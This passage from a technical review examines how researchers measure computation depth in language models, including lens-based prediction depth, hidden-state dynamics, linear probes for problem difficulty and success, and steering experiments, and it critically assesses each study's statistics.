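The tuned lens made the measure easy to apply to language models. Belrose and colleagues replaced the neighbours' prediction at each layer with the lens's top prediction. On questions from multiple-choice tasks, they compared the resulting depth with the training step after which the model's answer to the same question stays fixed. They used Pythia 12B, which has 143 evenly spaced training checkpoints.

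The Spearman correlation between prediction depth and learning time was positive on all eleven tasks, ranging from 0.156 on a test of textual entailment (RTE) to 0.660 on questions about everyday physics (PiQA). This is decent evidence that depth reflects something about the example and isn't just noise from the lens. But both quantities are based on the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions with four options, the correlation was 0.498 even though the model's accuracy was only 21.4%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that late answers are more often wrong.

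The correlation between how late in training an example is learned and how deep in the network its prediction settles depends heavily on the decoder. On QQP, a task about whether two questions have the same meaning, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The logit lens result alone would suggest that predictions for examples learned late in training settle in early layers. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of the eleven tasks.

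Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The image classifiers were small, and Belrose and colleagues tested a base model that chose its answers without writing out its reasoning. Current reasoning models produce thousands of tokens before they answer, and the prediction for each token settles at its own depth.

### Common words settle early

Depth also varies with the kind of word the model is about to produce. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models as the models continued passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, when the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first ranked top at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20.

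The early layers seem to predict common words whatever the context. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens was the top prediction more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% at the output. About 80% of those early predictions changed in later layers. A final prediction of "the" may therefore have a low depth partly because "the" was the default, and a rare word will usually have a high depth even if the context makes it obvious.

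Gupta and colleagues checked whether the lens itself was creating this pattern. They retrained it with the contribution of "the" reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common prediction in the early layers. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated those layers instead. The researchers attribute this to the logit lens's inability to decode early states, so its early predictions are a poor basis for measuring depth.

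The format of the task matters too. On multiple-choice questions, the models brought the valid options to the top of the list in roughly the first half of the network and chose between them in the second half. In a sentiment task, Pythia 6.9B favored "positive" on average until the last layer. An ordinary positive review might then appear to settle early and an equally clear negative one late. Even within one answer, depth varies: for correct factual answers of three tokens, Pythia reached the first token at about layer 27 and the third at about layer 12. (A later section deals with the layer at which a factual answer becomes readable.)

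A late prediction also need not mean that the model is doing more complex work. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this by skipping one layer at a time, mostly in Llama 3.1 70B, and measuring how much the later layers' contributions changed at later tokens. They summarised the effects e(l) in a depth score, the average layer number weighted by effect:

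d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

The score would rise if harder problems relied more on the later layers, but it didn't rise with the difficulty of competition problems from the MATH dataset or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Layers in the second half of the network mattered for the current token but hardly affected later ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mostly refine the probabilities of the next token.

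This is a serious objection to treating depth as effort, but not a conclusive one. The test used only 20 examples per level, and its score leaves out effects on the current token, where extra work in late layers on a hard prediction would appear. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps of a calculation, so the fixed depth may result from how large language models learn rather than from a limit of the architecture.

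### Counting late tokens in long answers

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, turned depth into a measure for whole answers. At each generated token t, they use the logit lens to decode the state after layer l into a distribution p(l), and compare it with the final distribution p(L) using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(t, l) = H((p(L) + p(l)) / 2) − ½ H(p(L)) − ½ H(p(l))

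H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. D is zero when the two distributions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where D is at most 0.5, and it counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of the network, which is layer 31 or later in the 36-layer GPT-OSS-120B. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of deep-thinking tokens in the answer.

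Unlike prediction depth, the rule uses the first layer at which the distribution comes close to the final one, even if the distribution moves away again in later layers. Under a first-match rule like this, the two photographs above would have depths of 2 and 7 instead of 4 and 10.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model configurations from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families on three sets of competition mathematics problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They sampled 25 answers per question, sorted the answers into five bins by deep-thinking ratio, and correlated the ratio with the average accuracy of each bin. The correlation was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and averaged 0.687. The best confidence measure, which uses only the output probabilities, averaged 0.605, and preferring shorter answers gave 0.594. These figures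 make all the measures look better than they are, because a correlation across five averages can be close to 1 even if the measure predicts individual answers poorly.

In a more practical test, the researchers sampled 48 answers to each question, kept the half with the highest ratio over the first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote among those. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, this method scored 94.7% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half as many tokens. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference is less than one problem. On GPQA-Diamond, selecting by output confidence did better than selecting by the ratio (76.0% against 74.7%).

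It is unclear what the ratio reflects in those 50 tokens. In the two sample answers that Chen and colleagues print, the opening mostly restates the problem. The result also depends heavily on the choice of distance. On the 2025 AIME, the correlation with accuracy was 0.869 for the Jensen–Shannon version but −0.698 for a version using the closely related Kullback–Leibler divergence. The researchers suggest that the Kullback–Leibler version is numerically unstable here. That is plausible, but if the ratio reflects a property of the model's computation, the correlation should ideally hold under both measures.

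### Movement across layers and generated tokens

A way to avoid the decoder is to measure how far the hidden states themselves move. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, recorded the states at every layer l and every generated token t, and computed two distances:

change across tokens: T(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t−1, l)‖

change across layers: S(t, l) = ‖h(t, l) − h(t, l−1)‖

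In a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, both tended to be larger when the answer was correct, especially near the end of the answer. The change across tokens differed over a broad range of the higher layers, and the change across layers only at a few. Furuya and Tanimura therefore combined them into one score (StALT), which averages the change across tokens and gives more weight to the layers where the state changes most:

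score = average over t of Σ w(t, l) · T(t, l), where w(t, l) = exp(S(t, l)) / Σ exp(S(t, k))

The sums run over layers. The exponential gives a layer whose state moves 5 units further than another's about 148 times the weight, so a few layers can dominate the score.

The tests covered five reasoning models and two others on mathematics, science and general knowledge. For the reasoning models, the table gives the AUROC for telling correct answers from wrong ones, next to a baseline that uses only the number of generated tokens, rating shorter answers as more likely to be correct.

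| Model | MATH-500, movement | MATH-500, length | GPQA-Diamond, movement | GPQA-Diamond, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Counting tokens does about as well as the movement score, and much better for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA-Diamond. But among Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 answers of similar length, the movement score still predicted which were correct, so it isn't merely a substitute for length. In the two models without reasoning training, the score was close to chance on MATH-500 (0.54 and 0.56).

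Furuya and Tanimura also tried to change the amount of reasoning directly. In Qwen3-4B, turning on thinking mode raised the score. Fine-tuning on worked solutions to the test problems lowered it, while accuracy rose slightly. This fits the view that the score reflects computation the model no longer needs once it has learned the solution. But consecutive states may also lie far apart because their tokens are of different kinds, as when an equation alternates between numbers and operators. The score leaves out the embedding layer to limit this effect, but the residual stream carries the embedding into later layers, so some of the effect probably remains.

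### Predicting the next hidden state

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, measure how much new information each hidden state contains. They insert an extra layer into the network that compresses each state h(t) into a code z(t) and rebuilds the state from it. A second component predicts the code from the earlier codes. Their measure, the PHi loss, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the state gives and what the earlier codes predict:

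PHi(t) = KL( q(z(t) | h(t)) ‖ p(z(t) | z(1), …, z(t−1)) )

Training minimises this quantity along with the usual next-token prediction error, so the code should keep only information that helps predict later tokens. A high value then means that the model has computed something useful that didn't follow from its earlier states.

The measure gives sensible results in simple cases. Herrmann and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on strings from small random automata, machines that emit a token each time they move between states. The PHi loss was high when the model had to work out an unfamiliar automaton from examples. It was low for memorised strings and for random noise, even though noise is the hardest to predict token by token. Among unfamiliar automata, the loss rose with the number of bits needed to describe the automaton, with a correlation of 0.37 after controlling for next-token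 error.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the relation to difficulty was much weaker. The PHi loss on worked solutions had a partial correlation of 0.079 with the difficulty level of MATH problems, which is statistically clear but accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers also compared pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one wrong. The correct answer had the higher PHi loss more often than not. Choosing the answer with the lower next-token error, which doesn't require hidden states, identified the correct one 71% of the time.

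Herrmann and colleagues found in a control experiment that the PHi loss rises when a model has to remember the first copy of a random sequence to predict the second, even though copying requires no reasoning. Their plain-language summary for the 2025 ICML conference therefore goes too far when it describes the method as detecting when a model is "thinking hard".

### Why late settling can accompany both failure and success

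In the PHi results, one measure was higher for harder questions and, among answers to the same question, higher for correct ones. Late settling may follow the same pattern. Hard questions could require more late computation than easy ones, and among answers to the same question, those with more late computation could be more likely to be right.

The same data can show that correct answers have a higher or lower share of late tokens than wrong ones, depending on whether a researcher compares answers within each question or pools them. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question 100 times each. On the easy question, the 90 correct answers average 12% late tokens and the 10 wrong ones average 10%. On the hard question, the 20 correct answers average 18% and the 80 wrong ones average 16%. Correct answers have the higher share on both questions. But when all 200 answers are pooled,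 the correct ones average 13.1% and the wrong ones 15.3%, because most of the wrong answers come from the hard question.

Furuya and Tanimura found a similar effect when they put a complete worked solution into the prompt. The average movement score fell among both correct and wrong answers, but the overall average stayed close to its original level because more answers were now correct, and correct answers have higher scores.

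This probably explains only part of the disagreement. The description of Chen and colleagues' five bins does not specify whether they mix answers to different questions. If they do, the high-ratio bins may contain more answers to easy questions, and those answers tend to be short. The ratio is a share of all tokens, so extra text that settles early lowers it. In the paper's example, a correct answer had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, while a wrong answer to the same problem had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. Despite its lower ratio, the wrong answer had far more tokens that settled late, about 3,850 compared with 700.

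The same thing happens when GPT-OSS-120B runs at a higher reasoning effort: its accuracy goes up and its deep-thinking ratio goes down. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens instead of more layers, and caution against comparing ratios between models or settings. (How reasoning length relates to human difficulty is a question for a later section.)

The ratio may predict success partly because it reflects how much mathematical notation an answer contains. In Chen and colleagues' illustration of a GPT-OSS answer, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. A successful derivation presumably contains a larger share of these late-settling tokens than an answer full of false starts and remarks about how to proceed. Comparing tokens of the same kind, such as numbers with numbers, would test this explanation.

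An image classifier avoids these complications because it makes one prediction per image from a fixed set of classes. There is no length to dilute the measure and no mix of common and rare words, so a late prediction mostly reflects a close decision between classes. A long answer from a language model also contains steps that may need late computation to be correct. Herrmann and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this when they looked only at pairs of MATH answers in which the wrong answer had the lower next-token error. A high PHi loss was strongly associated with the correct answer on hard questions, but not on easy ones. They tentatively suggest that the model tends to fail hard questions by writing a solution that is too simple, but fails easy ones for other reasons, such as a misconception.

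## Probing for how hard people find a problem

Prediction depth describes how hard an input is for one network. A linear probe can instead test whether a model's hidden states reflect how hard people find a problem, if human difficulty has been measured for a few hundred problems. On competition mathematics, such probes rank new problems by difficulty before the model starts its answer, and their ranking nearly matches the human one. It is less clear what information the probes rely on and whether the model itself uses it.

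### Turning success rates into difficulty scores

The share of people who solve a problem depends on who attempts it. A problem that 30% of national finalists solve is harder than one that 30% of beginners solve. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, separates the two influences by placing people's abilities and problems' difficulties on one scale. In its simplest form,

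P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of solving the problem. Someone with ability 0 who faces a problem of difficulty 1 has a chance of 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27. For multiple-choice questions, a variant adds the probability c of guessing correctly:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

With five options (c = 0.2), the same person would succeed about 42% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the observed results.

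*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) estimates the difficulty of problems in six datasets, three of which are relevant here. The AMC subset contains 3,975 problems from American mathematics competitions, ranging from a middle-school contest to the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The competitions publish the share of participants who solved each problem, or results from which it can be computed. Ding and colleagues fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to these shares, assuming that participants at each level are equally able from year to year, and rescaled the difficulties to between 0 and 1. A question about two people frosting cupcakes has a difficulty of 0.134, and a question about how many distinct integers a 16 × 16 table can contain has a difficulty of 0.784.

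The Codeforces subset contains 7,663 programming problems. Its scores come from Glicko-2, a rating system for players of games such as chess. Each attempt counts as a game between the contestant and the problem, so a problem's rating rises when strong contestants fail to solve it.

No human results were available for the 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, so Ding and colleagues calculated difficulty scores by applying IRT to language models' results on a public leaderboard. They then asked students which of two problems was harder, and the majority agreed with the scores on 94% of the pairs. This check was not independent, however, because the researchers had searched for the subset of language models whose results best matched the human rankings. They also left out pairs whose scores were too close to separate reliably.

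### Probes on 60 models

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, recorded the hidden states of 60 open models on 500 problems from each of these subsets. They fitted a separate linear probe for every layer and every token position between the end of the problem and the start of the answer, where a chat model's prompt has a few formatting tokens. They scored each probe by its average Spearman correlation in five-fold cross-validation.

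The table gives the best result on each dataset, the result for one of the smallest models, and an exponent α that describes how the score grows with model size.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Best of 60 models | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | People | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.045 |
| Codeforces | People | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.066 |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.020 |

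The best probes came from layers 35 to 42 of models with 70 billion parameters. Each model's score comes from its best layer and position, which were chosen using the same test groups the score is computed on, so the scores are somewhat too high. With 500 problems, this inflation is presumably small compared with the 0.3 gap between AMC and GSM8K.

To describe the effect of size, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the distance from a perfect score:

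1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

Here ρ is the Spearman correlation, N is the number of parameters, and C is a constant. At α = 0.045, increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the gap, 1 − ρ, by 10^(−0.045), or 0.90. A probe that scores 0.850 on one model would score about 0.865 on a model ten times as large, and halving the gap would require about five million times as many parameters. The law also fits loosely. Size accounts for 40% of the variation in the logarithm of the gap on AMC, which Lugoloobi and Russell call a strong relationship, and for 12% on GSM8K.

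The small models make the AMC result harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B presumably can't solve most competition problems, yet a probe on its hidden states ranks them by difficulty almost as well as a probe on a model 140 times its size. Ranking problems this way therefore seems to require much less than knowing how to solve them. Since the AMC subset mixes contests for different ages, a probe that recognised the style of each contest would put many pairs of problems in the right order. This explanation is less convincing on Codeforces, where the larger model has a clear advantage.

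### Human labels or different problems

The gap between AMC and GSM8K could come from the source of the labels or from the problems themselves. Lugoloobi and Russell attribute it to the labels, and conclude that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for other language models. But AMC problems, which range from mental arithmetic to olympiad combinatorics, are easier to rank than GSM8K's school word problems, which resemble one another. The GSM8K labels may also be noisier, which would lower the best correlation any probe could reach. In the examples Ding and colleagues print, the uncertainty of a difficulty score is between 0.018 and 0.085 for AMC, but 0.111 and 0.295 for the two GSM8K problems. And because Ding and colleagues selected the leaderboard models to match human judgements, the GSM8K scores are not a pure measure of difficulty for language models.

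A fair comparison needs both kinds of label for the same problems. The two can differ considerably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) estimated the difficulty of 500 Codeforces problems from the results of 32 models, and their estimates correlated at only 0.55 with the human-based ratings. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) probes for both kinds of label on the AMC problems and adds a baseline that uses only word frequencies, which the next section covers.

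The same confound affects an experiment on reinforcement learning. Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 of the harder problems from MATH. They used GRPO, a method in which the model samples several answers to each problem and training reinforces those with above-average reward for the group. Accuracy on the test set MATH500 rose from 64.7% to 76.2% by step 43 of 67. They fitted new probes to the model saved at each step. The AMC probes' scores held steady or improved, especially in the middle layers, while the GSM8K probes' scores fell by up to half in the early and middle layers.

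Lugoloobi and Russell also removed the linear trend over training from both the probe scores and the accuracy, then correlated what remained. Training steps with better AMC probes had higher accuracy (p < 0.001), and those with better GSM8K probes had slightly lower accuracy (p = 0.022). They suggest that reinforcement learning amplifies a stable human notion of difficulty and overwrites the noisier one derived from models.

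The data also fit a simpler explanation. MATH consists largely of competition problems and shares some with the AMC subset, so training on it could improve the model's representation of such problems but not of school word problems, regardless of who supplied the labels. The p-values are also probably too low, because neighbouring steps of one training run are not independent observations. Accuracy peaked at step 43 instead of rising steadily, so subtracting a linear trend would leave a curve, and probe scores could follow a similar curve for unrelated reasons.

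### The same problems in 21 languages

A probe that relies on English vocabulary should fail on problems in another language. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to translate the AMC problems into 20 languages. They trained probes on about 3,000 problems in one language and tested them on about 1,000 others in the same or a different language. The split was the same in every language, so no probe was trained on a translation of a test problem. The table gives the average Spearman correlations, with the average position of the best layer in brackets.

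| Model | Number of layers | Same language | Different language |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.822 (layer 30) | 0.783 (layer 16) |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.805 (layer 23) | 0.771 (layer 9) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16 | 0.797 (layer 12) | 0.761 (layer 6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.849 (layer 14) | 0.783 (layer 9) |

Probes transferred well between languages, and best from earlier layers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, using the layer that worked best within a language reduced the correlation in other languages by an average of 0.177. Civelli and colleagues infer that models first form a language-independent estimate of difficulty and later make it language-specific.

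The first half of this inference has better support than the second. Within the same language, using the earlier layer instead of the late one lowered the score by only 0.014, and the researchers picked the best layer by its score on the test problems, so some of that difference may be luck. "Early" and "late" are also relative. The best layer for transfer in LLaMA-3.1-8B is in the middle of the network, and in Qwen3-8B even the best layer within a language comes before the middle.

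Civelli and colleagues also argue that the transfer shows difficulty is more than a by-product of surface features of language. The transfer does rule out a dependence on particular English words. But a translated mathematics problem keeps its numbers and formulas, and a long problem usually stays long, so a probe that relied on notation or length would transfer too. A more demanding test would be to rewrite the problems with different formulas but the same difficulty.

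### Which attention heads carry the signal

Probing a layer doesn't show which of its components supply the information. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual attention heads that do. They used DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems whose difficulty ratings they describe as human annotations, and fitted a linear probe to the final layer's state at the last prompt token. For each attention head in that layer, they set the output of all the other heads to zero and measured how far the remaining output pointed in the probe's direction. A head's score is the average of this measurement for level 9 problems minus the average for level 3 problems.

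In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 pointed towards "easy", and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 towards "hard". In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a related model trained on the output of a reasoning model, heads 10 to 13 instead pointed towards "hard". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had no clear pattern.

To test these heads, Lee and colleagues doubled the output of one group and reduced the other group's to a tenth. Strengthening the "hard" heads and weakening the "easy" ones raised the probe's average estimate for level 3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8, and doing the reverse lowered it to 1.6. They call this causal evidence that the heads specialise in perceiving difficulty. However, the result largely follows from how they chose the heads, because they selected heads whose output changes the probe's estimate, and heads in the final layer add their output to the state that the probe reads.

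They therefore repeated the test with a second probe, trained on problems they had not used to choose the heads. The table shows the average change in this probe's estimate after adjusting the chosen heads, other heads with similar activation sizes, and random heads.

| Model | Intended change | Selected heads | Heads of similar size | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Easier | −0.135 | −0.158 | −0.370 |
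| Qwen | Harder | −0.045 | +0.064 | −0.139 |
| DeepSeek | Easier | −0.653 | +0.537 | −0.073 |
| DeepSeek | Harder | +0.379 | +0.833 | +0.039 |
| Llama | Easier | −0.273 | −0.056 | +0.010 |
| Llama | Harder | +0.003 | −0.030 | −0.082 |

Lee and colleagues say that the controls had much weaker or opposite effects, but this is clearly true only of the attempts to lower the difficulty estimate in DeepSeek and Llama. In Qwen, the model with the clearest pattern of heads, changing random heads lowered the estimate more than changing the selected ones did, and strengthening the "hard" heads slightly lowered the estimate instead of raising it.

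The effect on the answers is also inconsistent. On level 3 problems, strengthening Qwen's "hard" heads shortened the answers by 14.5%, which the researchers interpret as the model giving up early. In a separate test, strengthening the "easy" heads also shortened Qwen's answers, by 108 tokens on average. In Llama, strengthening the "hard" heads lengthened the answers by 267 tokens. These changes show that the heads influence the output, but not that they do this by representing difficulty.

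The probes' estimates correlated much less with the difficulty ratings after Lee and colleagues controlled for prompt length, topic and the entropy of the first output token. The Spearman correlation fell from 0.846 to 0.100 for Qwen, from 0.820 to 0.291 for Llama and from 0.866 to 0.427 for DeepSeek. When the researchers applied the probes to MATH500 without retraining, the correlations with that dataset's five difficulty levels were 0.467 for Qwen, 0.410 for Llama and 0.246 for DeepSeek. MATH500's coarse levels explain some of the drop from the original correlations, but a probe that measured mathematical difficulty in general should presumably have done better.

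### Steering along a difficulty direction

The weights of a linear probe also give a direction for steering the model towards "easy" or "hard". Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its AMC probe, using strengths from −3 (easier) to +3 (harder) while the model answered MATH500. At −3, accuracy improved at every level of predicted difficulty, the answers became shorter, and the model wrote more Python code. Steering towards "hard" generally lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, although a strength of +1 raised it on the hard ones.

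Their main example suggests that the improvement may instead come from stopping repetitive loops. The task is to find how many positive numbers there are, given their sum, the sum of their squares and the sum of their cubes. Both without steering and at +3, the model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached the length limit. At −3, it worked through the problem with code and reached the correct answer, 64. Steering at −3 clearly stopped the repetition here, but this doesn't mean that the model represented the problem as easier. Breaking such loops would by itself raise accuracy and shorten the answers, because an answer stuck in a loop runs to the maximum length and never states a result.

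Steering at +3 did not break the loop, so not every perturbation does. But testing a single direction and its reverse can't show that the direction has to concern difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell report no comparison with random directions of equal length or with directions at right angles to the probe's. They also don't report the effect separately for problems on which the unsteered output was coherent, and they acknowledge that the effect may be specific to this model. Civelli and colleagues cite the experiment as causal evidence that a difficulty direction steers behavior, but the experiment can't establish that much.

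Two steering tests from 2026 gave negative results. Gjølbye and colleagues pushed hidden states along a linear difficulty direction, but the shape of the states' path over the generated tokens did not change consistently with the strength of the push.

Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, defined difficulty as the logarithm of the number of tokens that Qwen3.5-4B generates for a problem, and trained probes to predict it from the prompt. Surface features of the text could explain about half of the variance in the probes' estimates. In a preregistered test on 60 problems, they pushed the prompt's hidden states at layer 15 by two standard deviations in either direction. To check that the push had reached the later layers, they read the probes' estimate from layers 16 to 32. It rose by 0.187 or fell by 0.186, depending on the direction of the push, compared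 with a rise of 0.012 for a random direction used as a control.

The model's behavior stayed the same. If reasoning length had followed the probes' estimate, it would have been roughly 30% to 45% greater after the push towards "hard" than after the push towards "easy". The measured difference was 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about −9% to +12%. Accuracy stayed between 93% and 96%, so the model still produced working answers, unlike in the "legitim" example.

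These results don't directly refute Lugoloobi and Russell, because the difficulty labels in both studies came from models instead of people. Ishraq and colleagues also tested only one layer and one steering strength, and their probe uses about 20 to 50 dimensions, most of which barely change when the model is steered along a single direction. But a fixed reasoning length can't explain the lack of an effect, because *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports directions that control how long a model reasons and are already present once it has read the question. A direction that predicts reasoning length may therefore differ from the one the model uses to set it.

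## Predicting whether a model will succeed before it answers

A problem that most people find hard may be easy for a language model, and vice versa, so predicting when a model will fail requires estimating that model's own chance of success. Several teams have trained probes to do this from the model's hidden states on the prompt. The probes usually do better than classifiers that use only the question's text, but often by a modest margin. In mathematics, the signal seems to depend more on the question than on the particular model answering it.

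### What counts as success

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The model success rate is the share of K sampled answers that are correct:

s = (1/K) · Σ correct(aₖ)

where correct(aₖ) is 1 if the k-th answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Other measures give a yes or no for each question. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, and its single answer is right or wrong. A majority vote (Maj@K) succeeds if the most frequent of K answers is right, and Pass@K succeeds if at least one of them is.

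Suppose a model answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9 to a question whose correct answer is 15. Its success rate is 0.2, it fails under Maj@5, and it succeeds under Pass@5. The greedy answer is probably 12.

The number of answers sampled per question also affects how noisy a probe's training labels are. If the true success rate is 0.5, an estimate from 5 answers has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.07 for 50 answers.

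### Human difficulty and model success on the same questions

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained linear probes for both properties on the AMC competition questions, whose human difficulty scores come from item response theory. They sampled 50 answers per question from the Qwen models and 5 from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model with three levels of reasoning effort. They fitted the probes on 640 questions, chose the layer and token position on another 160, and tested on 2,975, so the choice of layer did not inflate the test results.

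One baseline used only the question's length. Another used TF-IDF, which describes a text by its words and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. The table shows the Spearman correlations.

| Target and method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, hidden states | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
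| Human difficulty, words | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty, length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Success rate, hidden states | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate, words | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Success rate, length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Much of the human ranking can be predicted from the words alone. Measured by squared correlation, the words account for 52% to 55% of the variance in the ranks, and the hidden states account for 69% to 76%. A word such as "logarithm" presumably indicates which age group a question was written for. A probe score of 0.85 is therefore much less impressive than it would be if the words did not predict the ranking.

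For the success rate, word counts explain only 6% to 22% of the variance in the ranks, and the hidden states explain 16% to 41%. The probe's scores are lower than for human difficulty, but they exceed the word-count scores by slightly more (0.15 to 0.19, compared with 0.09 to 0.15). The hidden states therefore contain some information about success that word counts don't. However, word counts are a weak baseline because they ignore word order.

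The researchers conclude that difficulty for humans is easier to decode linearly than model success. For GPT-OSS, part of the gap may come from labels based on only five answers. This can't explain much of the gap for the Qwen models, whose labels were based on fifty.

On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, predicting Pass@5 success from the words worked nearly as well as predicting it from the hidden states. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the AUROC was 0.91 for the hidden-state probe and 0.86 for the words. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it was 0.81 for the probe and 0.83 for the words.

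### Longer reasoning

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* also reports that probes get worse as models reason for longer. Between the low and high reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-20B, majority-vote accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. But the accuracies are for MATH alone, while the AUROCs are averages over MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME competition, and the results for each dataset look quite different.

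| Dataset | Test questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC (not in the average) | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

On MATH, where accuracy rose to 92.0%, the probe did not get worse. Most of the fall in the average comes from the AIME, and without it the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. At the high setting the model got 28 of the 30 AIME questions right, so the AUROC there depends on how the probe ranked two failures against 28 successes.

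The AMC results are better evidence that longer reasoning makes success harder to predict. The AUROC fell by 0.10 on nearly 3,000 questions, and the correlation with the success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The researchers suggest that the success signal becomes less linearly accessible in the hidden states. But the word baseline, which doesn't use hidden states, also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25. The failures that remain at high effort may depend less on the question and more on chance. Ties could also be a cause, because if a model gets most questions right in all five attempts, those questions have the same success rate and can't be ranked against each other.

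If the signal were still present but no longer linear, a non-linear probe should recover it. At the high setting, a small neural network reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. This gain comes entirely from the AIME, where the network scored 0.858 and the linear probe 0.375, and where both scores depend on the ranking of the same two failures. The network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, and much worse at predicting the AMC success rate, with a correlation of 0.11 against 0.40. These results provide little evidence of a non-linear signal.

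Training a model to reason doesn't seem to make difficulty easier to predict from the prompt either. Gjølbye and colleagues used linear probes on the last prompt token to compare reasoning models with matched models that lacked this training. The two groups' hidden states moved differently during the answer, but the reasoning models showed no corresponding advantage in how well the probes predicted difficulty beforehand. On programming problems, the probes performed almost equally well on both groups.

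### What reasoning length follows

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues also compared the length of GPT-OSS's reasoning with both kinds of difficulty. Length rose with human difficulty at every setting, most clearly at high effort. They conclude that the model uses more tokens on problems people find hard, even those it solves reliably, and that length reflects human difficulty rather than the model's own uncertainty.

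The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. Longer answers also went with lower success rates, as we would expect if length followed the model's own difficulty. Because the two kinds of difficulty are correlated, separating them would require comparing questions with the same success rate but different human difficulty. The published comparison groups questions into bins and doesn't do this.

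The relation also depends on the type of problem. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that, in models trained on maze problems, reasoning length correlated with a maze's complexity only when the maze resembled the training data. The paper argues that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data. GPT-OSS has presumably seen many competition problems, so its behavior on the AMC may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

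### Predicting the value of an answer

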